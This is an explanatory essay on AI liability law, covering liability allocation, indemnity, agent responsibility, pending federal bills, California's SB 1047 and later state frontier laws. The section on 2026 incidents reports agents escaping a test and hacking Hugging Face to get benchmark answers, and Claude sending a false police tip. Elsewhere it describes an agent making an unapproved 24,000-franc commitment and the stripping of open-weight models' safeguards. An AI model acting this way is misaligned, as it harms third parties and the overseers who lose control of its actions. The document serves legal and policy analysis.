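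In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) recommended that Congress establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI. Arnold argued that victims know little about who in the supply chain was responsible, and that well-resourced companies can bargain among themselves over the final division of liability. This is a good argument for sparing victims an investigation, but it is less persuasive when a developer that was only 5% at fault has to pay for a crime that a stranger committed through a reckless deployer.

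The rule could also bankrupt small deployers, which Arnold wants to protect, although most plaintiffs would pursue the richer developer first. The AI LEAD Act would address this risk by letting a deployer seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

### How contracts move the cost

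The companies may have agreed beforehand to divide the final cost differently from the jury. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's liability. If the deployer had promised to indemnify the developer, under several liability it would owe the patients $20 million and the developer another $30 million. The patients never signed that contract, so they could still collect from the developer. But if the deployer had only $40 million, it could not pay both in full, and the patients might have to compete with the developer for the money.

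Arnold worries that a few developers with very desirable models can make smaller companies agree to indemnify them, even though those companies can neither fix the model nor pay for the harm. Arnold would have Congress limit these clauses but still let developers indemnify their users voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void the clauses. Many states already have similar laws for construction, which stop a general contractor from making a subcontractor pay for the general contractor's own negligence. That seems a sensible model for AI too, because a deployer should pay for its own decisions, such as connecting a model to a payment system without a spending limit, but can't correct a flaw in the developer's training.

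Developers can use disclaimers and liability caps to limit what they owe their customers. A contract might cap the developer's liability at the fees the deployer paid in the past year. If those fees were $200,000, the deployer could recover no more than that for its own lost business. Courts usually enforce such caps between companies but are much less willing to enforce them against a consumer who has suffered a physical injury.

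An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and often bars customers from bringing a class action. It usually binds only people who accepted the terms, so a hospital patient who never used an app could go to court even if the app's customers could not. A teenager who accepted the terms may be able to cancel the agreement, as minors generally can.

States have limited power to void arbitration clauses because a 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court relied on that law to override a California rule against many class-action waivers. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which would add a federal restriction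 on the terms of AI contracts.

### When somebody has altered the model

Developers can also disclaim responsibility by pointing out that someone changed their model. How convincing this is depends on what the change did.

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its letters to match the clinic's style, and the model later recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Investigators can check whether fine-tuning caused the mistake by asking the original model the same question many times. If the original makes the mistake about as often, the fine-tuning should not reduce the developer's responsibility. If only the fine-tuned model makes it, the clinic is more to blame, but the developer may still share responsibility. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's safeguards. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its API can test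 for this, while an ordinary clinic probably doesn't know the test is needed.

If a drug company heavily retrains a model, spending a year training it on its own chemical data, the original developer has supplied something closer to a raw material. Under the Third Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. If neither is true, the drug company alone should be liable.

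No natural point separates light fine-tuning from heavy retraining. California's SB 1047 would have drawn the line by the amount of computing power used to make the change. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger because a person can remove a model's safeguards with very little of it.

Two New York cases about machines suggest how a court might approach an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held the manufacturer not liable for defective design because the buyer had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court said a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable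 alteration.

A warning would not stop a criminal who deliberately removes safeguards, so the patients would do better to argue that releasing the weights was negligent. The court should then assess the release as though the safeguards did not exist, since the developer knew they wouldn't last. The developer should not be liable if the model without safeguards gives criminals little that they couldn't get from other models. But if it lets novices attack hospitals for the first time, the developer should be liable, even though a stranger altered the copy and committed the crime.

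Arnold suggests two ways for Congress to clarify developers' liability. It could hold developers strictly liable for malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, or it could require them to keep their weights secure. Arnold warns that a law penalizing developers only when weights are stolen would encourage them to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen. To protect open research, Congress could offer a safe harbor or apply strict liability only to the largest developers.

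Some developers of open-weight models are abroad, which is a problem for either approach. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American victim might win a judgment against a Chinese developer but never collect it. Strict liability would then fall mostly on American developers, while criminals could still download the foreign models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they do, though his company sells access to closed models.

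### Treating an AI agent like an employee

An agent can also do something harmful that neither its developer nor its user chose. The law has long dealt with a similar problem among employees through vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a courier carelessly runs over a pedestrian during a delivery, the courier's employer is liable. But a business that hires an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work, usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness.

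Some scholars would hold companies liable for their AI agents in the same way that employers are liable for their employees. If a company replaced its sales staff with an agent and the agent defrauded a customer, the company would owe what it would have owed for a dishonest salesperson. The customer wouldn't have to show that an engineer or manager had been careless. This result is attractive because a company should not be able to reduce its liability by automating a job.

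However, an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a proposal to make agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights. A legislature could probably avoid this step by making liability depend on whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. Courts would still have to decide what counts as intent, as they would under Ramakrishnan's proposal on crimes and intentional torts.

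It is also unclear who the employer is. The user gives the agent its task, the deployer decides which tools it can use, and the developer trained it and may be able to shut it down. Making the deployer pay would most closely resemble ordinary employment, but it could leave a small business paying for behaviour that only the developer can correct. Like other forms of strict liability, the rule could also discourage useful services.

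*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan et al., 2026) describes a Stanford white paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. California already has this rule, but it doesn't determine how to divide the damages among the developer, deployer and user.

### Looking at how the person and the agent worked together

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts divide responsibility by examining how the person and the AI interacted. When the person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. In other cases, using the AI is closer to working with another person.

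In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because the man chose the goal and the agent chose the means. He generally shouldn't be responsible for a commitment he never approved. The developer or deployer may be, if it let the agent make large commitments without asking him. But if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, a jury could put part of the blame on him. In most states, if the jury found him 40% responsible, his damages would be reduced by 40%.

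Sometimes an AI gives advice and a person acts on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao compares this to a professional who relies on a consultant. The developer should bear more responsibility if its product presented invented cases as real ones it had found, and the lawyers should bear more if they ignored clear warnings to check.

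An agent may also start pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, which Yao calls autonomous drift. In employment law, an employer is no longer vicariously liable when an employee abandons the job to do something for himself, which is called a frolic. Yao argues that the user likewise stops being responsible when an agent drifts, and that the developer should then be strictly liable for a defective design.

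To tell these situations apart, a court would examine the agent's log for a goal the user set and a chain of steps leading from it to the harmful act. It would also check whether the agent had permission for the act and whether it asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, expensive or harmful to outsiders. Yao would require developers to build in these confirmations, show users how uncertain the AI's advice is, check that long-running agents are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If a company's logs were missing or inadequate, a court could infer that complete logs would have hurt its case.

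These requirements are useful because a jury can understand them without knowing how a neural network works. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them, and that nobody has tested the framework against courts' decisions.

A human contractor who makes a mistake, or an employee on a frolic (acting for their own purposes outside the job), is personally liable to the victim. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so Yao holds the developer liable instead. The comparisons with human workers also have a gap here, because neither the law on contractors nor the law on frolics explains why the developer should be liable. Yao therefore turns to product liability for the drifting agent, and the victim has to win the familiar arguments about whether the agent is a product and whether its design was defective.

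### The incidents of 2026

The agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face ran on a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). 葉 puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Under Yao's framework, this is probably not drift, because the agents were using unauthorised means to reach a goal that OpenAI had set. But the distinction would not help OpenAI, because it was the developer, deployer and user, and would still bear any share of responsibility that a jury moved between those roles.

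Hugging Face was the direct victim, and its losses are probably mostly what it spent investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. If the intrusion exposed customers' data, those customers might sue OpenAI, and perhaps also Hugging Face for inadequate security. OpenAI could try to shift some responsibility to Hugging Face, but it would be hard to blame Hugging Face for failing to fix a software flaw that nobody had reported. The more serious obstacle to a claim by Hugging Face is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

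The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over financial losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires an intentional intrusion. Stanciuc notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that intent is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that, under current law, an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and no one would be liable. He makes a fuller case for reform in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

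Anthropic's incidents did less damage. On October 9, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. In one case, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. As with Hugging Face, there was no outside deployer to share the cost.

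The operators of these websites would probably struggle to recover damages. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged the company's computers or interfered with how they worked. A website that merely received a false form is in a similar position. If the tip had led police to arrest an innocent person, that person could have sued over a much more serious injury, but would still have had to prove that Anthropic was careless.

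The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure by warning developers that they must report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The two incidents raise a problem for that position, because in both it is clear which company's agents were responsible but still doubtful whether the victims could make the company pay.

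### The Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 reports that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers of agents that hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

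This test for developers is close to ordinary negligence. Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a more lenient standard, under which AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company is reckless if it consciously ignores a serious risk, but it can be negligent without noticing the risk. The difference matters especially for criminal penalties, since the law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone.

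In a case like Hugging Face, the developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. The dispute would be over whether it had contained them properly. OpenAI itself would not face the bill's criminal penalties over the July attack, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish past conduct under a new criminal law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already support some civil cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested going further than negligence by letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Most Republicans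 on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Congress appears not to have voted on it since.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 (Targeted News Service). Lawmakers use such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

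The two proposals would therefore treat a careful developer differently. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but its agent still breaks into a supplier's computers and deletes the supplier's records. The developer would have a good defence under the Hawley-Murphy bill but not under Trahan's draft. If a careless deployer had also contributed to the damage, a jury applying Trahan's rule might have to divide responsibility between the deployer, which was at fault, and the developer, which was not.

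## What California's SB 1047 would have made developers answer for

In late August 2024, two years before Trahan released her draft, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill relied on the ordinary standard of reasonable care but would have let the state act before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A disclosure law, SB 53, followed in 2025. While SB 53 was pending, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as narrower than SB 1047.

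State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote SB 1047, amended it several times, and many accounts describe versions that never reached the governor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version both houses passed and sent to the governor.

### Which models and which harms

The bill's main duties fell on developers of covered models. Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the operations threshold each year, but not the cost threshold, which rose only with inflation.

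If training a model with 10^26 operations cost $120 million in one year and $60 million two years later, the bill would apply to the first model but not the second, even if both were equally dangerous. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, opponents called it nonsensical that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape rules that still bound the first company. Wiener added the cost threshold to keep small companies out of the bill as computing became cheaper.

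A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, responsibility was supposed to stay with the original developer. However, the definition of a "covered model derivative" is poorly drafted, because it includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Read literally, the definition excludes those copies. A court could probably still have included them by treating each copy as a covered model itself, since its original training had cost more than $100 million.

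The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
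- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill did not say how many deaths counted as mass casualties. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own acts did not cause or "materially enable". According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether a criminal could have done the same thing without the developer's model. The bill's definition of critical harm would not have covered the suicides behind many of the current lawsuits against OpenAI.

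### What a developer had to do

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing critical harm, before training began. The plan had to explain how the developer would test the model, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer could choose the methods, but it had to follow the plan as written, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

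Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. The tracing requirement would have helped victims of cyberattacks find out which developer to sue.

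The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer would not have had to prove that the model was safe. A court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, presumably by weighing the danger against the model's benefits. The same standard would have applied to a company's own use of a model, such as to write its software, but not to training or "reasonable evaluation".

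That exception would have mattered in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The bar would have applied only if the test was not a reasonable evaluation. But the bill also imposed a broader duty, starting before training, to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. The state could have argued that OpenAI broke this duty by failing to contain its agents.

The developer also had to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of the model under its control. It did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, so the requirement did not ban open-weight release. But a developer planning to publish weights still had to consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. If novices could use it to attack a power grid, a jury might well have found the release unreasonable.

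From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year and produced a report for publication, again with sensitive parts removed. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required large cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules for auditors and its changes to the computing threshold.

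### Penalties and the $500 million misunderstanding

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million, or 4% and 12% of the $500 million threshold in the definition of critical harm.

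These sums are small for a frontier developer. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to spend $40 million on testing, a $20 million penalty would not have changed the decision. The attorney general could also have sought damages for the harm itself, including punitive damages, which would have mattered far more after a disaster. The bill did not say how any of that money would reach the victims.

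Weil criticised an earlier version for tying the penalty to training costs, which are easy to calculate but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Under the enrolled text, a developer that trained an equally dangerous model for half the price would have faced half the maximum penalty.

SB 1047 would have made a developer liable only if it violated the bill, though many people believed that $500 million in damage caused by its model was enough. A company that complied would have owed nothing under the bill, even after a catastrophe. The $500 million figure helped define the disasters a developer had to guard against, and the state could have sought a penalty without proving a loss of that size.

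The state could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a developer skipped the hacking tests in its safety plan, and a criminal then used the model to wreck $30 million worth of a hospital's computers. If the tests would have prevented the attack, the state could have sought a penalty even though the loss was far below $500 million. A chatbot's bad medical advice would usually not have led to a penalty, because the bill's precautions were not meant to prevent that kind of injury.

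The consequences for a first violation involving the $200 million model would have been as follows:

| What happened | Civil penalty | Court order | Damages under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer complied, but its model contributed to $500 million of damage | None | None | None |
| Developer never published its plan, and nobody was endangered | None | Possible | None |
| Violation created an imminent threat to public safety | Up to $20 million | Possible | None unless harm followed |
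| Violation caused $30 million of damage to a hospital | Up to $20 million | Possible | Possible |
| Violation caused $500 million of damage | Up to $20 million | Possible | Possible |

Even people who had studied the bill described its enforcement terms in ways that differ from the enrolled text. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. In one summary in *Guide to SB 1047*, a long and favourable reading of the near-final version, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that fines required a violation that caused or materially enabled critical harm. The enrolled text contained neither limit and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction for any violation. Anthropic (2024) warned Newsom in an August letter that this power could lead to overreach.

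Nathan Calvin points out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant an injunction only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. On that reading, the state might have struggled to get an order against a developer whose only failure was a late document, but would have had a good case against one about to release a dangerous model without testing it.

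### What the bill added to negligence law

Wiener and his opponents argued for months about whether SB 1047 created new liability. In a July 1 open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied to two of the bill's most vocal critics, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, but that under his bill only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

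Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that contracts often prevent customers from suing for purely financial losses, so existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. It added that the bill's audits, penalties and shutdown orders went well beyond tort law.

Wiener was right that developers already had to take reasonable care, and a contract with customers is no defence against a claim by an injured stranger. But the bill also gave the state new powers, as Andreessen Horowitz said, and Wiener's letter understated them. He wrote that the state could act only after a catastrophe, but the version then before the legislature allowed large penalties even if nobody had been harmed.

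The bill would also have changed negligence cases. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care under the bill, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, but they would have given a jury something more concrete to judge than competing estimates of a catastrophe's probability.

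Private plaintiffs could not have sued under the bill, but it would probably have helped them too. It preserved their existing rights, so a patient injured in a large cyberattack could have invoked California's presumption of negligence by showing that the developer skipped a test SB 1047 required. After a smaller attack, the developer would have argued that the presumption did not apply because the legislature was concerned only with catastrophes.

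Finally, the bill voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. It also let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

### Who asked for the amendments

The early changes mostly answered complaints from startups and open-source developers. Wiener wrote in his letter that he added the $100 million threshold out of concern for startups. In June, he clarified that developers did not have to be able to shut down modified copies outside their control. The bill remained ambiguous about unmodified models until the final amendments, and critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li continued to say that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI.

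The most important changes to liability came on August 15, after Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Anthropic objected that the state could impose large penalties for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had spent months writing its own plan and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. It wanted the state to require a plan, punish lies about it, and otherwise penalize developers only after a catastrophe showed that the plan was deficient.

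Anthropic argued that developers should have to investigate how people might misuse their models and take reasonable measures to stop them. A laptop manufacturer could not realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, it said, but a developer can train a model to refuse. This was a notable concession, because Anthropic would have been a likely defendant and did not ask to escape liability for its customers' crimes.

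Wiener accepted much of Anthropic's proposal. He limited civil penalties for developers' safety violations to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. He dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. But he kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the checks on cloud customers, which it wanted to remove.

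Wiener also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the familiar duty of reasonable care. Critics had claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, although the earlier text said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Y Combinator had helped spread a claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener called this "categorically false". Perjury requires a deliberate lie, but he still removed the perjury provision.

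Brookings thought the limit on enforcement before harm significantly weakened the bill. Suppose the developer of the $200 million model committed a violation that had a 1% chance of leading to harm. Under the old text, the developer risked a penalty of up to $20 million as soon as the state discovered the violation. Under the new text, unless the risk was imminent, the expected penalty was at most 1% of that, or $200,000. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, but only if the office learned of the violation in time.

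The concessions moved Anthropic from conditional support to judging that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but they did not win over most of the industry. The Senate approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 2024) and the final one by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

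### Should California have gone first?

Supporters thought California should act because it was home to so many of the companies and Congress was unlikely to act. Anthropic told Newsom that national security risks might be best handled in Washington, but that it doubted Congress would act in time. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that developers would not need a licence. Mowshowitz made the more tactical argument that if an AI disaster happened first, legislators would respond with something the industry liked much less.

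Some of the strongest objections came from California Democrats in Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) had often defended the state's laws against federal preemption, but they thought the state should defer to Congress this time. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties, and that controls on the physical ingredients of weapons would do more good. They also worried that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator.

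OpenAI also wanted federal regulation instead, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. But no federal law imposed these duties, so the bill mostly duplicated voluntary commitments and unfinished guidance.

Opponents worried most about open-weight models. In an earlier letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing weights if they were liable for other people's misuse, and that some would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. The R Street coalition predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually end. Both letters came before the August amendments, but the concern remained because a developer still could not take back released weights after discovering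 a danger.

The bill was meant to discourage some releases, and it would have done so. Under the final text, a developer whose model gave criminals no material help would have had a good defence. The decision would have been harder for a model that offered large benefits to researchers but might also have been of some use to attackers. A cautious company might have kept that model's weights private even if a jury would eventually have approved their release.

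Andreessen Horowitz thought companies would leave California to avoid the bill, while Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business there. The enrolled text defines a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without requiring that the person do business in California. Courts would probably have required some connection to the state, but selling access to Californians would likely have been enough, so moving the head office to Texas would not have helped much. The firm also claimed that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, but that claim never reached a court.

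Weil had the opposite complaint, that the bill did too little. He preferred strict liability and compulsory insurance, because it would be extremely hard to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one at the time. A legislature that modeled its law on SB 1047 would have adopted a fault-based system.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He did not reject state regulation or liability. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, and called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

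He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is less persuasive, because a model that can break into a hospital's network still has that ability when a company uses it to answer customers' emails, and a developer that publishes weights can't know where people will use them. The duties were limited to preventing catastrophes, so an email assistant would not have needed separate safeguards for every trivial task.

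The two objections are hard to satisfy together. Extending the bill to smaller models would have covered the startups that its opponents wanted to protect, and the Government Operations Agency could not have extended it because the $100 million threshold was fixed. Newsom could reasonably have asked for a test based on what a model can do, but a developer needs to know whether the rules apply before training, when nobody has yet measured the model's abilities.

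### Which predictions have events tested?

Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse could arrive within one to three years. A year later it discovered the Claude Code extortion campaign, and in June 2026 OpenAI warned about biological threats. Lofgren's 2024 objection that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers now looks weaker. Still, neither the extortion nor the Hugging Face intrusion appears to have caused close to $500 million in damage, so the catastrophes that SB 1047 was written to prevent are still only predictions.

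These cases also weakly support the bill's focus on the largest developers. The models involved came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but large companies that monitor their models are more likely to discover and report misuse.

The doubts about Congress were justified, since more than two years after the veto, federal liability for frontier developers exists only in bills and drafts. Wiener's claim that developers could already face lawsuits has also held up. OpenAI faces dozens of cases, though the plaintiffs may not win.

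Mowshowitz's prediction of a harsher response is partly coming true. The Hawley-Murphy bill includes criminal liability, which SB 1047 did not, and Trahan's draft goes beyond reasonable care, though neither has become law. Calvin made a more modest prediction in a statement issued by Senator Scott Wiener's office after the veto, saying that SB 1047 had inspired a national movement. States later passed frontier-model laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

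Because SB 1047 was vetoed, we don't know whether it would have driven companies out of California or made them abandon open weights. SB 53's effects are poor evidence on this because that law doesn't settle who pays for harm. Lofgren and Eshoo's narrower point, that models released elsewhere would still reach California over the internet, looks sound now that anyone can download Kimi K3 from China. That point shows the limits of a state law on open weights, but it doesn't justify letting a Californian company release a dangerous model without testing it.

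The Hugging Face intrusion would have been the first serious test of the bill. Bonta is now asking a judge to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, a doctrine with no specific rules for AI testing. Under SB 1047, he could have read OpenAI's full safety plan and audit report before suing, then sought an injunction on the grounds that OpenAI had breached a duty written for frontier developers. He would still have had to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

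## How one state's law passed to other states

A state's law binds only the people and companies within that state's reach, so legislators and judges in New York don't have to follow California's laws. Lawyers normally use "precedent" for a court ruling that later courts must respect. A state's AI law is a precedent only in the looser sense that it influences what other governments and companies do.

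One state's law can influence other states in four ways. Legislators elsewhere can copy its text. Companies can apply its standard nationwide because that is cheaper than treating each state differently. Governors and lobbyists can judge later bills against it, which makes anything stricter look like a departure. Officials in other states can also watch the first state enforce it and learn what works. Legislators can copy a bill, and others can compare later bills to it, even if it never becomes law, so SB 1047 could influence New York even after Newsom vetoed it.

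### Three laws from one template

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after that veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan covering ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. They must follow the plan and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the bill specifies penalties only for large developers.

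New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer. The three laws share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

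| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act as passed | New York RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus some smaller models trained from these | Same as California | Same as California |
| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Same as California | Same as California |
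| Harm the law aims to prevent | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as amended RAISE Act |
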